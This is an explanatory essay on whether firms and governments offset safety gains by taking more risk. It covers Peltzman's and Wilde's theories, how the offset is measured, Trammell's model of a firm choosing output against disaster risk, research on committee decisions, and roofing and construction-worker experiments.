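# Whether organizations and governments offset safety gains by taking more risk

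## What risk compensation is and how an organization could show it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made an action less likely to cause harm, or less harmful when it goes wrong. A driver whose car has better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and so lose some of the protection the brakes provide. Economists and psychologists developed the idea for drivers, and much of the evidence still comes from roads. But firms, public agencies and states also acquire safer equipment and better procedures, and they too could respond by taking more risk, such as by running a production line faster, drilling a deeper well or releasing an AI system earlier. Whether they do is harder to establish, because an organization decides through committees, budgets and written rules, and its risk-taking can't be measured as directly as a driver's speed.

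### Peltzman's study and Wilde's theory

The modern debate began in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman published *The effects of automobile safety regulation*. In the 1960s the United States government had begun to require new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices, but the studies assumed that people drove the safer cars just as they had driven the old ones. Peltzman used pre-regulation accident records and data on income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and the cost of accidents to project the death rate without the rules. The actual rate was no lower than his projection, and he concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". In his data over time, fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died than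 he would have expected, and non-fatal accidents had gone up. His cross-sectional comparison did not show the same shift.

His explanation was that drivers accept danger in exchange for what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills, saved minutes). A safety device makes a given intensity less dangerous, so they drive more intensely. The theory does not predict how much more. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook treatment, gives an example of a driver whose preferences produce an offset of exactly 100 percent, then notes that other preferences would give a different figure.

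In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" but maintains that his critics dispute only the size of the response. That somewhat understates the disagreement. Leon Robertson, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's The effects of automobile safety regulation*, removed what he considered distorting measures from the model and found that regulation had reduced deaths, with no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering effect of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model on richer data and found little or no offset, though he later reported signs of it in seat-belt data from New Zealand and the United States. The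 results seem to depend considerably on the data and the model.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior whenever the risk they perceive differs from it. According to the theory, people eventually offset a safety gain completely unless their target changes, so only measures that change the target have a lasting effect. Supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply while the change was unfamiliar, then climbed back as drivers got used to it. This is decent evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't show that they return to a fixed target after a permanent safety improvement, which is the disputed part of the theory.

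The evidence on that part counts against Wilde. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991), by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, reports that the American death rate per mile travelled was over 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988. When Evans was writing, the rate was also over 800 percent higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstates. Converting these figures to risk per hour still leaves large differences. A defender of Wilde can reply that people's target level of risk changed. But *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) records critics' complaint that the theory explains neither how people set their target nor how anyone could measure it. If the target can change without anyone observing it, the theory is compatible with any death rate.

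Wilde's practical lesson for employers was to reward people for being safe. He cites two American mines with incentive plans, followed for 11 and 12 years, where days lost to accidents fell to about 11 percent of their earlier level in one and about 2 percent in the other. These drops would be just as likely if miners had no fixed target level of risk and simply responded to bonuses, or if they came back to work sooner after an injury.

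Reviews of individual behavior now mostly conclude that people adapt to some safety measures, but that the offset is usually partial and varies widely by setting. The 24 comparisons in the Science Serving Society chapter range from safety gains larger than engineers expected to measures that made people less safe. For example, relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unmarked ones. There is little evidence of compensation for bicycle helmets. Of the 23 articles in the systematic review *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, 18 did not support the hypothesis and three gave mixed results. For face masks, the rapid review *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* found 19 papers and judged the evidence inconclusive. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a roughly full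 offset in Formula One, where safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers make their living by using any extra safety margin to go faster, and a firm in a highly competitive market may be more like them in that respect than like a commuter.

### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that changed conduct takes back:

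*offset = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ reduction expected with conduct unchanged)*

Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and fits guards to its machines. Engineers expect the guards to prevent 40 injuries a year if everyone goes on working as before, but injuries fall by only 30, to 70. The offset is the share of the expected reduction that was lost, which here is 1 − 30/40, or 25 percent. It would have been 100 percent if the factory had still recorded 100 injuries, and 125 percent if it had recorded 110, which would have left the workforce worse off than before the guards. If injuries had fallen to 50, the offset would have been −25 percent, meaning that people had become more careful. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) explains how this might happen. Better brakes, for example, can make attentive driving more worthwhile because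 attention now prevents more crashes.

The calculated offset depends on whether the engineers' estimate of 60 was right. If the guards could never have brought injuries below 70, the true offset is zero and the engineers were optimistic. Evans, whose formula this is in slightly different notation, preferred the term "human behavior feedback" because calling a shortfall "risk compensation" assumes a cause before anyone has found it. Injury counts can also mislead. After one Nigerian state made motorcycle helmets compulsory, recorded deaths per 100,000 registered motorcycles rose from 94 to 255 over comparable two-year periods. Taken at face value, this rise means the offset was far greater than the expected safety gain. Evans marked the result as doubtful, partly because the authorities may have become better at recording casualties.

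Whether people offset a safety gain also depends on which harm one counts. Essential Scholars' *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) cites a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased. The extra accidents offset hardly any of the reduction in serious injuries, but they meant more wrecked cars.

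A further complication is exposure, or how much of the risky activity goes on. Total harm is exposure multiplied by harm per unit of activity, and exposure can rise while harm per unit falls. According to LibreTexts, American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, but total deaths barely changed, from 36,254 in 1994 to 36,650 in 2018, because Americans were driving many more miles.

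A construction company does 1,000 crane lifts a year and injures someone in two of them. It then buys a new crane that halves the risk of each lift. If it now does 3,000 lifts a year, it will injure three people instead of two. The offset is zero per lift but 200 percent on the yearly total, because the company could have expected one injury fewer and got one more. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports only one should say which it is. The rise counts as risk compensation if the company took on jobs it used to turn down as too dangerous, but not if orders happened to pick up that year. The additional lifts presumably built something, so a higher total doesn't by itself prove that the decision was bad.

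### Risk compensation and its neighbours

Risk compensation is one of several processes that end with an organization running more risk than outsiders expected, and a chemical plant can illustrate them all. The plant shows risk compensation if it installs an automatic shutdown system and its managers then run the reactor closer to its temperature limit because a runaway reaction has become easier to stop.

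Suppose instead that the plant buys fire insurance and puts off maintenance. A neglected pump is still as likely to start a fire, but now the insurer pays for the damage. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Vrolix explains that it arises because the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. Writers often treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same thing. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* gives moral hazard as another name for risk compensation, and Vrolix uses the terms interchangeably when she discusses the evidence. But they differ, because if the plant had to pay for every loss itself, the moral hazard would go away, while the managers with the new shutdown system would still have a reason to turn up the heat.

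Crowding out means doing less safety work because others have done more. For example, a chemical plant might disband its fire crew after the town trains its fire brigade for chemical fires. Other people's safety work can also have the opposite effect. In a model of airline baggage checks that Hoy and Polborn discuss, an airline that accepts bags from connecting flights without screening them benefits more from its own screening when other airlines screen too.

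Drift can happen without any new safeguard. For example, a plant postpones a valve inspection by a month and nothing breaks, so the next year it postpones by two, and after some years the longer interval becomes normal. The usual example is NASA's Space Shuttle programme. From outside, drift can look a lot like risk compensation, because in both cases managers rely on a safety margin they believe they have. That belief comes from a new protection in risk compensation and from a run of luck in drift.

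These processes probably often operate together in a real plant, but they call for different remedies. For example, making the plant liable for its losses does little to reduce drift if the managers believe the valve is fine.

### Three tests for an organization

To show that an organization has compensated for a safety improvement, one needs evidence of three things:

1. A safeguard lowered the risk of given conduct.
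2. The organization changed its conduct because of that safeguard.
3. Someone measured the net effect on risk.

Showing risk compensation requires a safety improvement for the organization to compensate for. It also requires evidence that the organization responded by taking more risk, because a weak device or a busier year could equally explain a smaller gain than expected. A case with both but no measure of how much of the gain was offset shows a response without showing its size, and the organization may still have ended up much safer than it began.

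The Science Serving Society chapter describes a small 1976 driving experiment that illustrates what meeting all three involves. Evans and a colleague set a test car's acceleration to either high or low and asked drivers to say when they would still pull out across the path of an oncoming car. The higher acceleration added half a second of safety margin. With it, the same drivers in the same car accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, giving back about three quarters of the added margin.

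Evidence that clean is rare even for drivers. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that most road-safety research cannot separate a device's effect from drivers' response to it. Experiments remove the real danger that makes people trade safety for speed, which is a fair objection to the half-second result, since it came from closed roads. Police files contain only crashes, so they omit the journeys on which a device prevented one. National totals avoid that bias but can answer fewer questions. The lack of data on cases where a safeguard worked is probably a worse problem for organizations, because much of what outsiders know about decisions inside a firm or an agency comes from inquiries after a disaster. These inquiries leave out firms that installed the same safeguard, changed nothing else and went a decade without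 a disaster.

Organizations also differ from drivers in who takes the risk. A driver who speeds up makes the decision, saves the time and risks his own safety, even if pedestrians bear some of the harm in Peltzman's figures. In an organization, directors often make the decision, shareholders and customers gain, and workers, neighbours or passengers get hurt. Economic models that treat the firm as one decision-maker leave this out. A machine guard doesn't make a director feel safer if he was never at risk of losing a hand in the press. But it can reduce the pressure that injuries put on the firm through fines, lawsuits, higher wages and bad publicity, so an organization's response should depend on how strong that pressure was before the guard was installed.

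James Hedlund describes risk compensation as people "using up" their additional safety. He proposed four conditions for it, which Vrolix sets out: the person notices the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change, and they are free to do so. Organizations differ from drivers on nearly all of these. Drivers don't respond to the reinforcing beams hidden in their car doors because most don't know about them, whereas a firm employs engineers who know what its new equipment can withstand. A firm may also have a stronger motive to change if it has close competitors, but much less freedom to do so if a regulator or the terms of a licence determine how it operates.

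The second test therefore requires evidence of a decision by someone with authority over the work. A machinist with cut-proof gloves may start handling blades more casually, but that is individual risk compensation, even though it happens in a factory. The organization itself compensates when a manager raises the quota because workers have the gloves.

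## A firm as one decision-maker, and what changes with a committee

A manager who raises the quota because the workers have better gloves is weighing extra production against a smaller chance of injury. The simplest way to work out how far the quota should rise is to treat the whole firm as one person making the choice. The economist Philip Trammell published such a model in 2024. His running example is a company deploying AI, but the same mathematics applies to anyone who benefits from a product unless it causes a disaster. In the model, a rational firm can respond to better safety by taking so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely. Whether this happens depends on what the firm stands to gain and lose, and on how much it was holding back before safety improved.

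### The firm's choice of output

The firm chooses a level of output, C. More output can mean more units, faster operation or a more ambitious product, and it brings both more value and more danger. S is the safety work others have done before the firm decides. The firm does no safety work of its own, so S cannot crowd any out and complicate the result.

If the firm had to fix its output before the safety work arrived, the extra safety could only help. Real firms can adjust their output, but only after a delay, and Trammell points out that risk is lower during that delay.

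The chance of avoiding disaster, which he calls survival, is

*P = e^(−C/S)*

where e is about 2.718. A firm that produces nothing survives for certain. One whose output equals S survives with a probability of 1/e, or about 37 percent. If S doubles and the firm doubles C, the chance of survival stays where it was.

A disaster is worth zero to the firm, and survival is worth C + k, where C is the firm's output. Trammell measures output by its value to the firm, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of value, even if the tenth unit takes far more barrels or flights than the first.

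The constant k is how much better off the firm would be producing nothing than suffering the disaster. For an oil company deciding whether to drill a difficult field, k is the value of the other fields, staff and reputation that it would keep by not drilling but lose in a blowout that destroyed the company. The constant is large for a prosperous firm and close to zero for one that will go bankrupt without its new product.

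Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of surviving gives the firm's expected value:

*V = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

A small increase in output raises the value of surviving by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion of 1/S. The firm should go on adding output while the gain is larger than the loss and stop when they are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

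*C = S − k*

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of V is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero at C = S − k. If S is below k, the derivative is negative even at zero output, so the firm produces nothing.

Putting the best choice into the survival formula gives P = e^(k/S − 1). When k is positive, P falls as S grows.

When k = 1, the firm produces nothing at S = 1, and survival is 100 percent. At S = 2 it produces one unit, and survival drops to about 61 percent. At S = 4 it produces three units, and survival is about 47 percent. Further safety work reduces survival towards a lower limit of 37 percent.

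At S = 2, the firm does best by producing one unit and accepting a 39 percent chance of disaster. Producing nothing is worth 1 to the firm, producing one unit is worth 0.61 × 2, or about 1.21, and producing two units is worth about 1.10.

When S rises from 2 to 4, an engineer who expected output to stay at one unit would predict that the chance of disaster would fall from 39 to 22 percent. Instead it rises to 53 percent, an offset of about 178 percent of the predicted reduction.

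Trammell explains the result by comparing safety work to a price cut. The firm gives up some of its chance of survival to produce output, and when S doubles it can produce twice as much for the same loss of survival chance. A shopper who finds carrots at half price may spend the savings on more potatoes, or she may replace potatoes with carrots. A firm with k = 0 uses the whole safety gain to increase output and leaves its survival chance unchanged. A firm with a positive k increases output so much that its survival chance falls. When S is low, such a firm stays small and safe because nearly everything it could lose is the k it already has. As safety improves and output grows, k becomes small relative to C, and the firm behaves more like one that started with k = 0.

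The percentages depend heavily on the survival curve. Trammell also considers a survival probability of 1 − C²/S, under which the first small increases in output add almost no risk. With k = 1, survival works out to 89 percent at S = 1, 85 percent at S = 2 and 81 percent at S = 4. Better safety still lowers survival, but much less sharply.

He also says his results hold for a survival chance of S/(C + S), which is only partly right. Safety still makes output less risky under that curve. But once S exceeds k, the firm's expected value keeps growing however much it produces, so no finite output is best and the formula C = S − k no longer applies. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size, and the 47 percent figure isn't a forecast for any real plant.

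### Why a limit on output matters

So far the firm could always gain by producing more. Trammell thinks this assumption is unrealistic, and dropping it changes the result a great deal. Suppose the firm could use at most three units of output, even if accidents were impossible. The table compares this firm with the earlier one, again with k = 1.

| Safety (S) | Output, no limit | Survival, no limit | Output, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
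|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

Up to S = 4 the two firms are identical. After that the limited firm gains nothing by trading away extra safety, so all of it raises survival, which climbs back to about 74 percent at S = 10. The offset is 178 percent between S = 2 and S = 4, then zero between S = 4 and S = 10. Comparing only S = 2 with S = 10 would give an offset of 55 percent. A study's result can thus depend on which part of a technology's history it covers, even if the firm follows the same rule throughout.

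Trammell illustrates the limit with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Making planes safe enough to use therefore increased the number of crashes. But later safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, and airlines had little reason to offset that gain by taking more risks, because flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little on the ticket.

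Motor racing is different because a driver who goes slightly faster may win. Racing drivers stay well below the speed they would choose if they couldn't be hurt, so any extra protection lets them go faster. The roughly full offset in Formula One fits this explanation but is a weak test of it, because Trammell already had evidence of strong compensation in American stock-car racing when he proposed the explanation.

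He applies the same reasoning to heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. He argues that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, many more people would take it, and it might eventually kill more people than alcohol does. This thought experiment illustrates a case far from the limit, but it is not based on data and omits the laws against heroin, which also keep use down.

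The diameter of a pipeline, the number of trained crews or the size of the market could limit an organization's output. One can ask managers what they would do differently if a given accident could never happen. A new safeguard against that accident may change their plans a lot if they would double production, but probably won't if they are already producing all they can sell.

An abrupt limit is a simplification, as Trammell acknowledges. The gains from extra output shrink gradually as a firm approaches its maximum, so the risk still reduces its output slightly, and it still produces slightly more when safety improves. Limits can also move. If the limited firm at S = 10 found a way to make nine units useful, it would produce nine, and its chance of survival would fall from 74 to 41 percent with no change in its safety work. The firm could grow this way only because it had never fully used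 its existing safeguards.

### When the firm bears only part of the loss

Trammell doesn't apply his model to insurance or liability, but a small extension covers both. The figures that follow are inferences from his formula.

Suppose that after a disaster the firm keeps something worth *b*, either because an insurer pays out or because the owners can walk away from debts larger than the company. Its expected value is then

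*V = P × (C + k) + (1 − P) × b = P × (C + k − b) + b*

The final term, *b*, doesn't depend on what the firm does, so the firm chooses as if its k were k − b. With k = 1 and b = 0.5, an idle firm loses only half as much in a disaster as it otherwise would, and the firm produces S − 0.5. Its chance of survival is 61 percent at S = 1, 47 percent at S = 2 and 42 percent at S = 4. For a firm that bears the whole loss, the chances at the same values of S are 100, 61 and 47 percent.

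The partly insured firm runs more risk at each of these levels, which is moral hazard. But its survival falls less with each improvement in safety, because it was already taking so much risk. Between S = 2 and S = 4, its offset is 126 percent, compared with 178 percent for the fully exposed firm. An inspector who looked only at what changed after a new safeguard would conclude that the insured firm was more responsible.

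If not operating is as bad for a firm as an accident, k = 0. An example is a young company that will run out of money by spring unless it ships its product. Such a firm sets C equal to S, so its chance of survival is 37 percent at any level of safety, and the offset is complete. This resembles Wilde's risk homeostasis, but the firm has no target level of risk. It is maximizing expected value, and the constant 37 percent comes from the survival curve.

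A negative k describes a firm that would rather have the disaster than close, perhaps because it expects a government rescue after a disaster but not after an ordinary business failure. With k = −1, survival is about 14 percent at S = 1, 22 percent at S = 2 and 29 percent at S = 4. Among the versions of the model without an upper limit, this is the only one in which safety work helps, and the firm it helps is extremely dangerous to begin with.

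The people who live near the plant may have a much larger k than the firm does. Suppose they value output as much as the firm but put the worth of an undisturbed life at 10. When S goes from 1 to 2, the firm starts producing and its expected value rises from 1 to 1.21. The neighbours' expected value falls from 10 to about 6.7, because they now have a 39 percent chance of losing everything. If they had chosen the level of output, they would have allowed none until S passed 10. The safeguard therefore leaves them worse off, even though the firm behaves rationally throughout.

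### Safeguards that don't make extra output cheaper

The model assumes that safety work reduces the risk added by extra output, but some safeguards don't. Suppose a relief valve halves the danger at the firm's present output of one unit but does nothing if the firm produces more. At S = 2 and k = 1, the firm has a 78 percent chance of survival if it stays at one unit. If it expands, its chance falls to what it would be without the valve, so it doesn't expand and the offset is zero. Trammell similarly concludes that people who worry about compensation should, other things equal, make the moderate use that was going to happen anyway safer, without making the ambitious use safer too.

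Hoy and Polborn approach the same problem by modeling how a safeguard changes the benefit of being careful. In their model, people take more precaution if a new technology makes a little extra precaution more worthwhile, and less if it makes it less worthwhile. Technology that limits the size of a loss, such as an airbag, always lowers precaution because there is less loss to prevent. Technology that makes accidents rarer can raise or lower precaution. Rumble strips at the edge of a road wake drowsy drivers, so they reduce the benefit of stopping for a rest, whereas better brakes can increase the benefit of paying attention.

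A factory manager could sort equipment in the same way. A sprinkler system limits the damage from a fire, so the manager has less reason to keep the storeroom tidy. A gas sensor that gives operators ten minutes' warning may give the manager more reason to want alert operators, because they can use the time to respond. The firm in Trammell's model chooses only how much to produce, so the model leaves out cases in which a safeguard makes people more careful.

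In Hoy and Polborn's model, each person's risk also depends partly on how careful everyone else is, so a driver who takes less care harms the others. If drivers relax enough, a free safety improvement that every driver would welcome on its own can leave them all worse off. In Trammell's basic version, the firm at least gains from what it does. Models with several competing firms are even more complicated.

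Firms may also misjudge how safe they are. Trammell shows that a firm that always believes it has twice its actual safety will produce 2S − k. With k = 1, its true survival is 37 percent at S = 1, 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4. These rates are much lower than before, and more safety work still lowers survival.

The larger danger is a firm that overrates each improvement. If it treats safety as S² when it is really S, its survival falls from 100 percent at S = 1 to 22 percent at S = 2 and about 2 percent at S = 4. A firm that underrates each improvement takes on less extra risk in response than it would with accurate information. Honest testing that shows a safeguard to be weaker than managers thought can therefore reduce risk, even though the safeguard itself hasn't improved. The same logic also favours letting managers underestimate a good safeguard, which is a less comfortable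 conclusion.

### From one mind to several

A company's directors can have different values of k, because they have different shareholdings and careers and may disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Suppose three directors have k values of 0.5, 1 and 3. At S = 2 they would choose outputs of 1.5, 1 and 0. If they vote by majority, the middle director gets her way, because each director prefers outputs closer to their own best choice on either side of it. The company produces one unit and behaves like Trammell's firm with k = 1.

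If any director can veto an increase, the most cautious one decides. Output is then zero at S = 2 and one unit at S = 4, and survival at S = 4 is 78 percent instead of 47. The board still compensates for added safety, but it starts at a higher S and with a much higher chance of survival. If the most eager director is also a chief executive whom nobody can overrule, output is 1.5 at S = 2 and 3.5 at S = 4.

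This is again an inference from the model, and it assumes that directors vote for what they privately think best. Directors also change their minds in meetings, so it matters whether groups reason about risk differently from their individual members.

Economists have some evidence that groups come closer than individuals to the rational decision-maker of the model. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter, reviews laboratory experiments comparing the two. In one type, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, so they have to work out how others are reasoning. Teams of three were quicker than individuals to learn to play well. Groups were also less prone to some errors in judging probability. But in games where players could gain by trusting each other, groups tended to trust less and keep more for themselves.

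If this carries over to firms, a board may follow C = S − k more closely than a single manager would. It might calculate the value of a safety margin more accurately, be less reluctant to use it, and give less weight to the neighbours.

In a 1961 master's thesis at MIT, James Stoner found that groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Later experiments complicated this finding, and David Myers and Helmut Lamm concluded in a 1976 review that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Discussion might therefore make a board of cautious engineers more cautious and a board of risk-tolerant salespeople less cautious. Neither finding is a reason to expect committees in general to be safer.

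Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested the idea that groups correct their members' errors. They ran three large experiments in which groups made foreign-policy choices, and looked for three known biases: discounting an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was intended, and gambling to avoid a certain loss. Some groups had a hierarchy and others decided as equals. Both kinds were as biased as individuals, and neither reduced the biases significantly. More diverse groups did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

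The gambling bias is the most relevant here. Managers who regard a missed deadline as a certain loss may accept a risk that they would refuse if they were ahead of schedule, and this experiment suggests that putting the question to a committee won't stop them. The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Charness and Sutter's review. In a number game, a player who sees the answer can often demonstrate it to the others, but no one in a group can prove that an adversary's offer is sincere. Judging the risk of a rare accident is probably more like judging the offer.

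Groups may also be slow to change their minds. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues, reports another large experiment, in which people judged how determined an adversary was and then received new information. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and revised them less. A committee that treated a new safeguard the same way would compensate slowly and perhaps incompletely, because it would still think of the work as dangerous. It would also be slow to react if the safeguard turned out not to work. However, the experiment was about judging a hostile government, so its results may not apply to judgments about equipment such as a pump.

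Who sits on the committee matters in real decisions as well as in experiments. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Kertzer and three co-authors collected 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. This supports treating an organization as a mixture of people with different values of k, in which the leader's k isn't the only one that counts. But the evidence is observational and presidents choose their advisers, so some of the advisers' apparent influence may reflect what the president already intended to do in that crisis.

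Most laboratory subjects are students or members of the public, whereas company boards consist of experienced people who have usually risen by making decisions. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is the broadest check on whether this difference matters. He gathered 162 experimental comparisons in which researchers gave the same treatment to ordinary people and to political elites, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in 39 comparisons (24 percent), or 19 (just under 12 percent) after a correction for the false positives that so many tests will produce.

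He also compared the answers of 5,741 members of the elite and 20,479 members of the public to 1,504 matched foreign-policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes was as low as 0.38 in one survey year, but it was between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and the public therefore came from leaders' demographics rather than anything they had learned in office.

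That seems to support generalizing from students to executives, although Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a weakness in the experimental half. They removed 23 comparisons that they judged to be placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, and pooled similar treatments within the same study. The share of significant differences after correction rose from 12 to 23 percent, but the main conclusion still holds.

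The weakness is that most of the treatments hardly affected anybody. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites. A treatment that moves neither group can't show whether they would respond differently to one that worked. Of the 30 treatments that moved the elites, 63 percent had significantly different effects on the two groups. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases in which elites reacted strongly makes a gap more likely, and Guntermann and Lenz warn that the number of cases is small. Still, it leaves the similarity of elites and ordinary people less certain than the original 12 percent suggests. Their check on attitudes was more favorable to Kertzer. Among people who had received no treatment, they found a correlation of 0.87 between elite and public answers.

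These studies compare groups with individuals, or elites with the public, but none tests risk compensation itself, because no participant received a safeguard and then chose how much risk to take. A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could pay individuals and committees for simulated production, deduct money for accidents, and then halve the accident rate for a randomly chosen subset. They could also vary who bears the loss, cap production for half the groups, and give one member a veto in others. The deductions would be small compared with what a real disaster costs a firm, but the experiment would at least show whether a committee uses up a safety margin faster or more slowly than an individual does.

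## Factories, building sites and fuel tanks

Researchers have given the same building workers more or less protection and recorded how much risk they took. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on employers. Economists' evidence on employers comes mostly from government inspections, insurance and metal prices, and much of it addresses a slightly different question. Workers and employers are worth examining separately because a worker who leans over a new guardrail and a manager who shortens the schedule because of it can have the same effect on injury figures.

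### Roofers in a simulator

Sogand Hasanzadeh, a civil engineer, studied how people respond to fall protection for her doctorate at Virginia Tech, working with the engineer Jesus de la Garza and the psychologist Scott Geller. Participants fixed asphalt shingles to a real section of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, on a laboratory floor. Wind, street noise and 3-D glasses gave them the impression of working 20 feet up in a suburb. They did the job under three conditions, in random order: with no fall protection, with a fall-arrest system that would catch them if they fell, and with both that system and a guardrail. Sensors on their heads and ankles recorded where they stood and how far they leaned.

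With more protection, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it more and spent longer in positions from which they could fall. Risk-taking rose by as much as 55 percent, according to *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh. The dissertation behind the experiments, Mohammadhasanzadeh's *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), also reports more near misses and a stronger response when participants had the guardrail. The same people worked under all three conditions, so the result can't be due to bolder people getting the better equipment.

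The 55 percent figure measures conduct rather than injuries, which may change by a very different amount. Suppose that falls rose by the full 55 percent and that a harness prevented serious injury in nine falls out of ten. Neither assumption comes from the experiments. An industry that used to have 100 serious injuries a year would, on these assumptions, have 15.5, compared with 10 if conduct had not changed. The change in conduct would offset about 6 percent of the safety gain. It would offset the whole gain if the harness prevented only about 35 percent of serious injuries.

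A rail also makes standing near an edge less dangerous, so some of the recorded risk-taking may have been a sensible use of the rail. The near misses are harder to explain this way, though a near miss in a harness is less alarming than one without. *Productivity-Safety Model* (2020), a companion paper on the same simulated task, argues that safeguards might become counterproductive because people who feel safer also want to work faster. The dissertation makes a more cautious claim, that the results don't necessarily mean the devices are completely ineffective.

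Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment* describes the participants as 33 students with at least a year of construction experience. They weren't professional roofers. They also couldn't fall off the roof, which probably made them bolder under every condition, but it's unclear whether this made the difference between conditions larger or smaller.

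De la Garza explains the results with Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, comparing people to thermostats. The experiments don't test that theory, because sensors that track a person's position can't show whether the total danger stayed the same at each level of protection.

A later experiment added time pressure, which employers control. Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022), in *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers' decision dynamics under time pressure*, had 33 students move three live power lines from an old pole to a new one in virtual reality. Students who got too close to a line saw and heard a simulated electrical explosion. They first worked at their own pace. Then, in varying order, they worked with a time limit ten seconds shorter than their first attempt, and with the same limit while doing a memory exercise. They could earn extra money by finishing on time. Under time pressure,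 they misjudged risks, relied too much on their protective equipment and made more dangerous decisions.

The students had the same gloves, insulated pole and fall-arrest system throughout, so the experiment shows how people respond to a deadline rather than to added protection. Varying both would be more useful. If a harness made people slightly careless at their own pace and very careless under a deadline, the manager who set the deadline would largely determine how much the workers compensated.

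De la Garza and colleagues also describe cases in which people who adopted one safe habit picked up others. Pizza-delivery drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80 percent or more of intersections, while managers at another store imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also used their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors also kept further away from others. The researchers credit the feeling of having a choice. That's plausible, but cautious people may be more likely to do both, and the pizza result may reflect other differences between the two stores.

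### What building workers report

For *Risk Compensation in Construction Workers' Activities*, Feng, Wu and colleagues watched work on a building site in Sydney and talked informally to people there. They drew up a questionnaire covering 15 situations in which workers might rely on their protection to take a risk. One question asked whether workers would go higher on a steep roof with a harness than they normally would without one, and another asked about over-reaching from a ladder while wearing protective equipment. The researchers handed out 95 questionnaires and got 63 usable ones back.

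The average answers to the 15 questions ran from 3.60 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 (much less likely to take the risk) to 5 (much more likely), with 3 as neutral. All the averages were significantly above neutral. Workers with at least ten years' experience gave higher answers than less experienced workers on every question. On the first question, for example, they averaged 4.23 and the less experienced 3.62. Workers who had never been injured on the job also gave higher answers on every question than those who had.

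The answers show what workers think they would do, and the averages don't measure injuries. The researchers picked the situations because they already suspected risk compensation there, and questions that link protection to risk-taking may encourage people to agree that one leads to the other. If veterans really do rely on their equipment more than newcomers, the roofing experiments, which used students, would understate the response of professional roofers.

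Feng and colleagues also interviewed three people in depth. All three agreed that protective equipment makes workers more confident, but they gave other reasons for taking risks too. Workers wanted to save money, get to the next job, or finish the painting today so that nobody had to set up the scaffold again tomorrow, and managers pressed them to keep up with the programme or speed it up. A survey of workers can therefore pick up the effects of an employer's decision without anyone noticing. If a site manager buys harnesses and then tightens the programme, his workers will truthfully report taking more risks in harnesses, even if the tighter programme is the cause.

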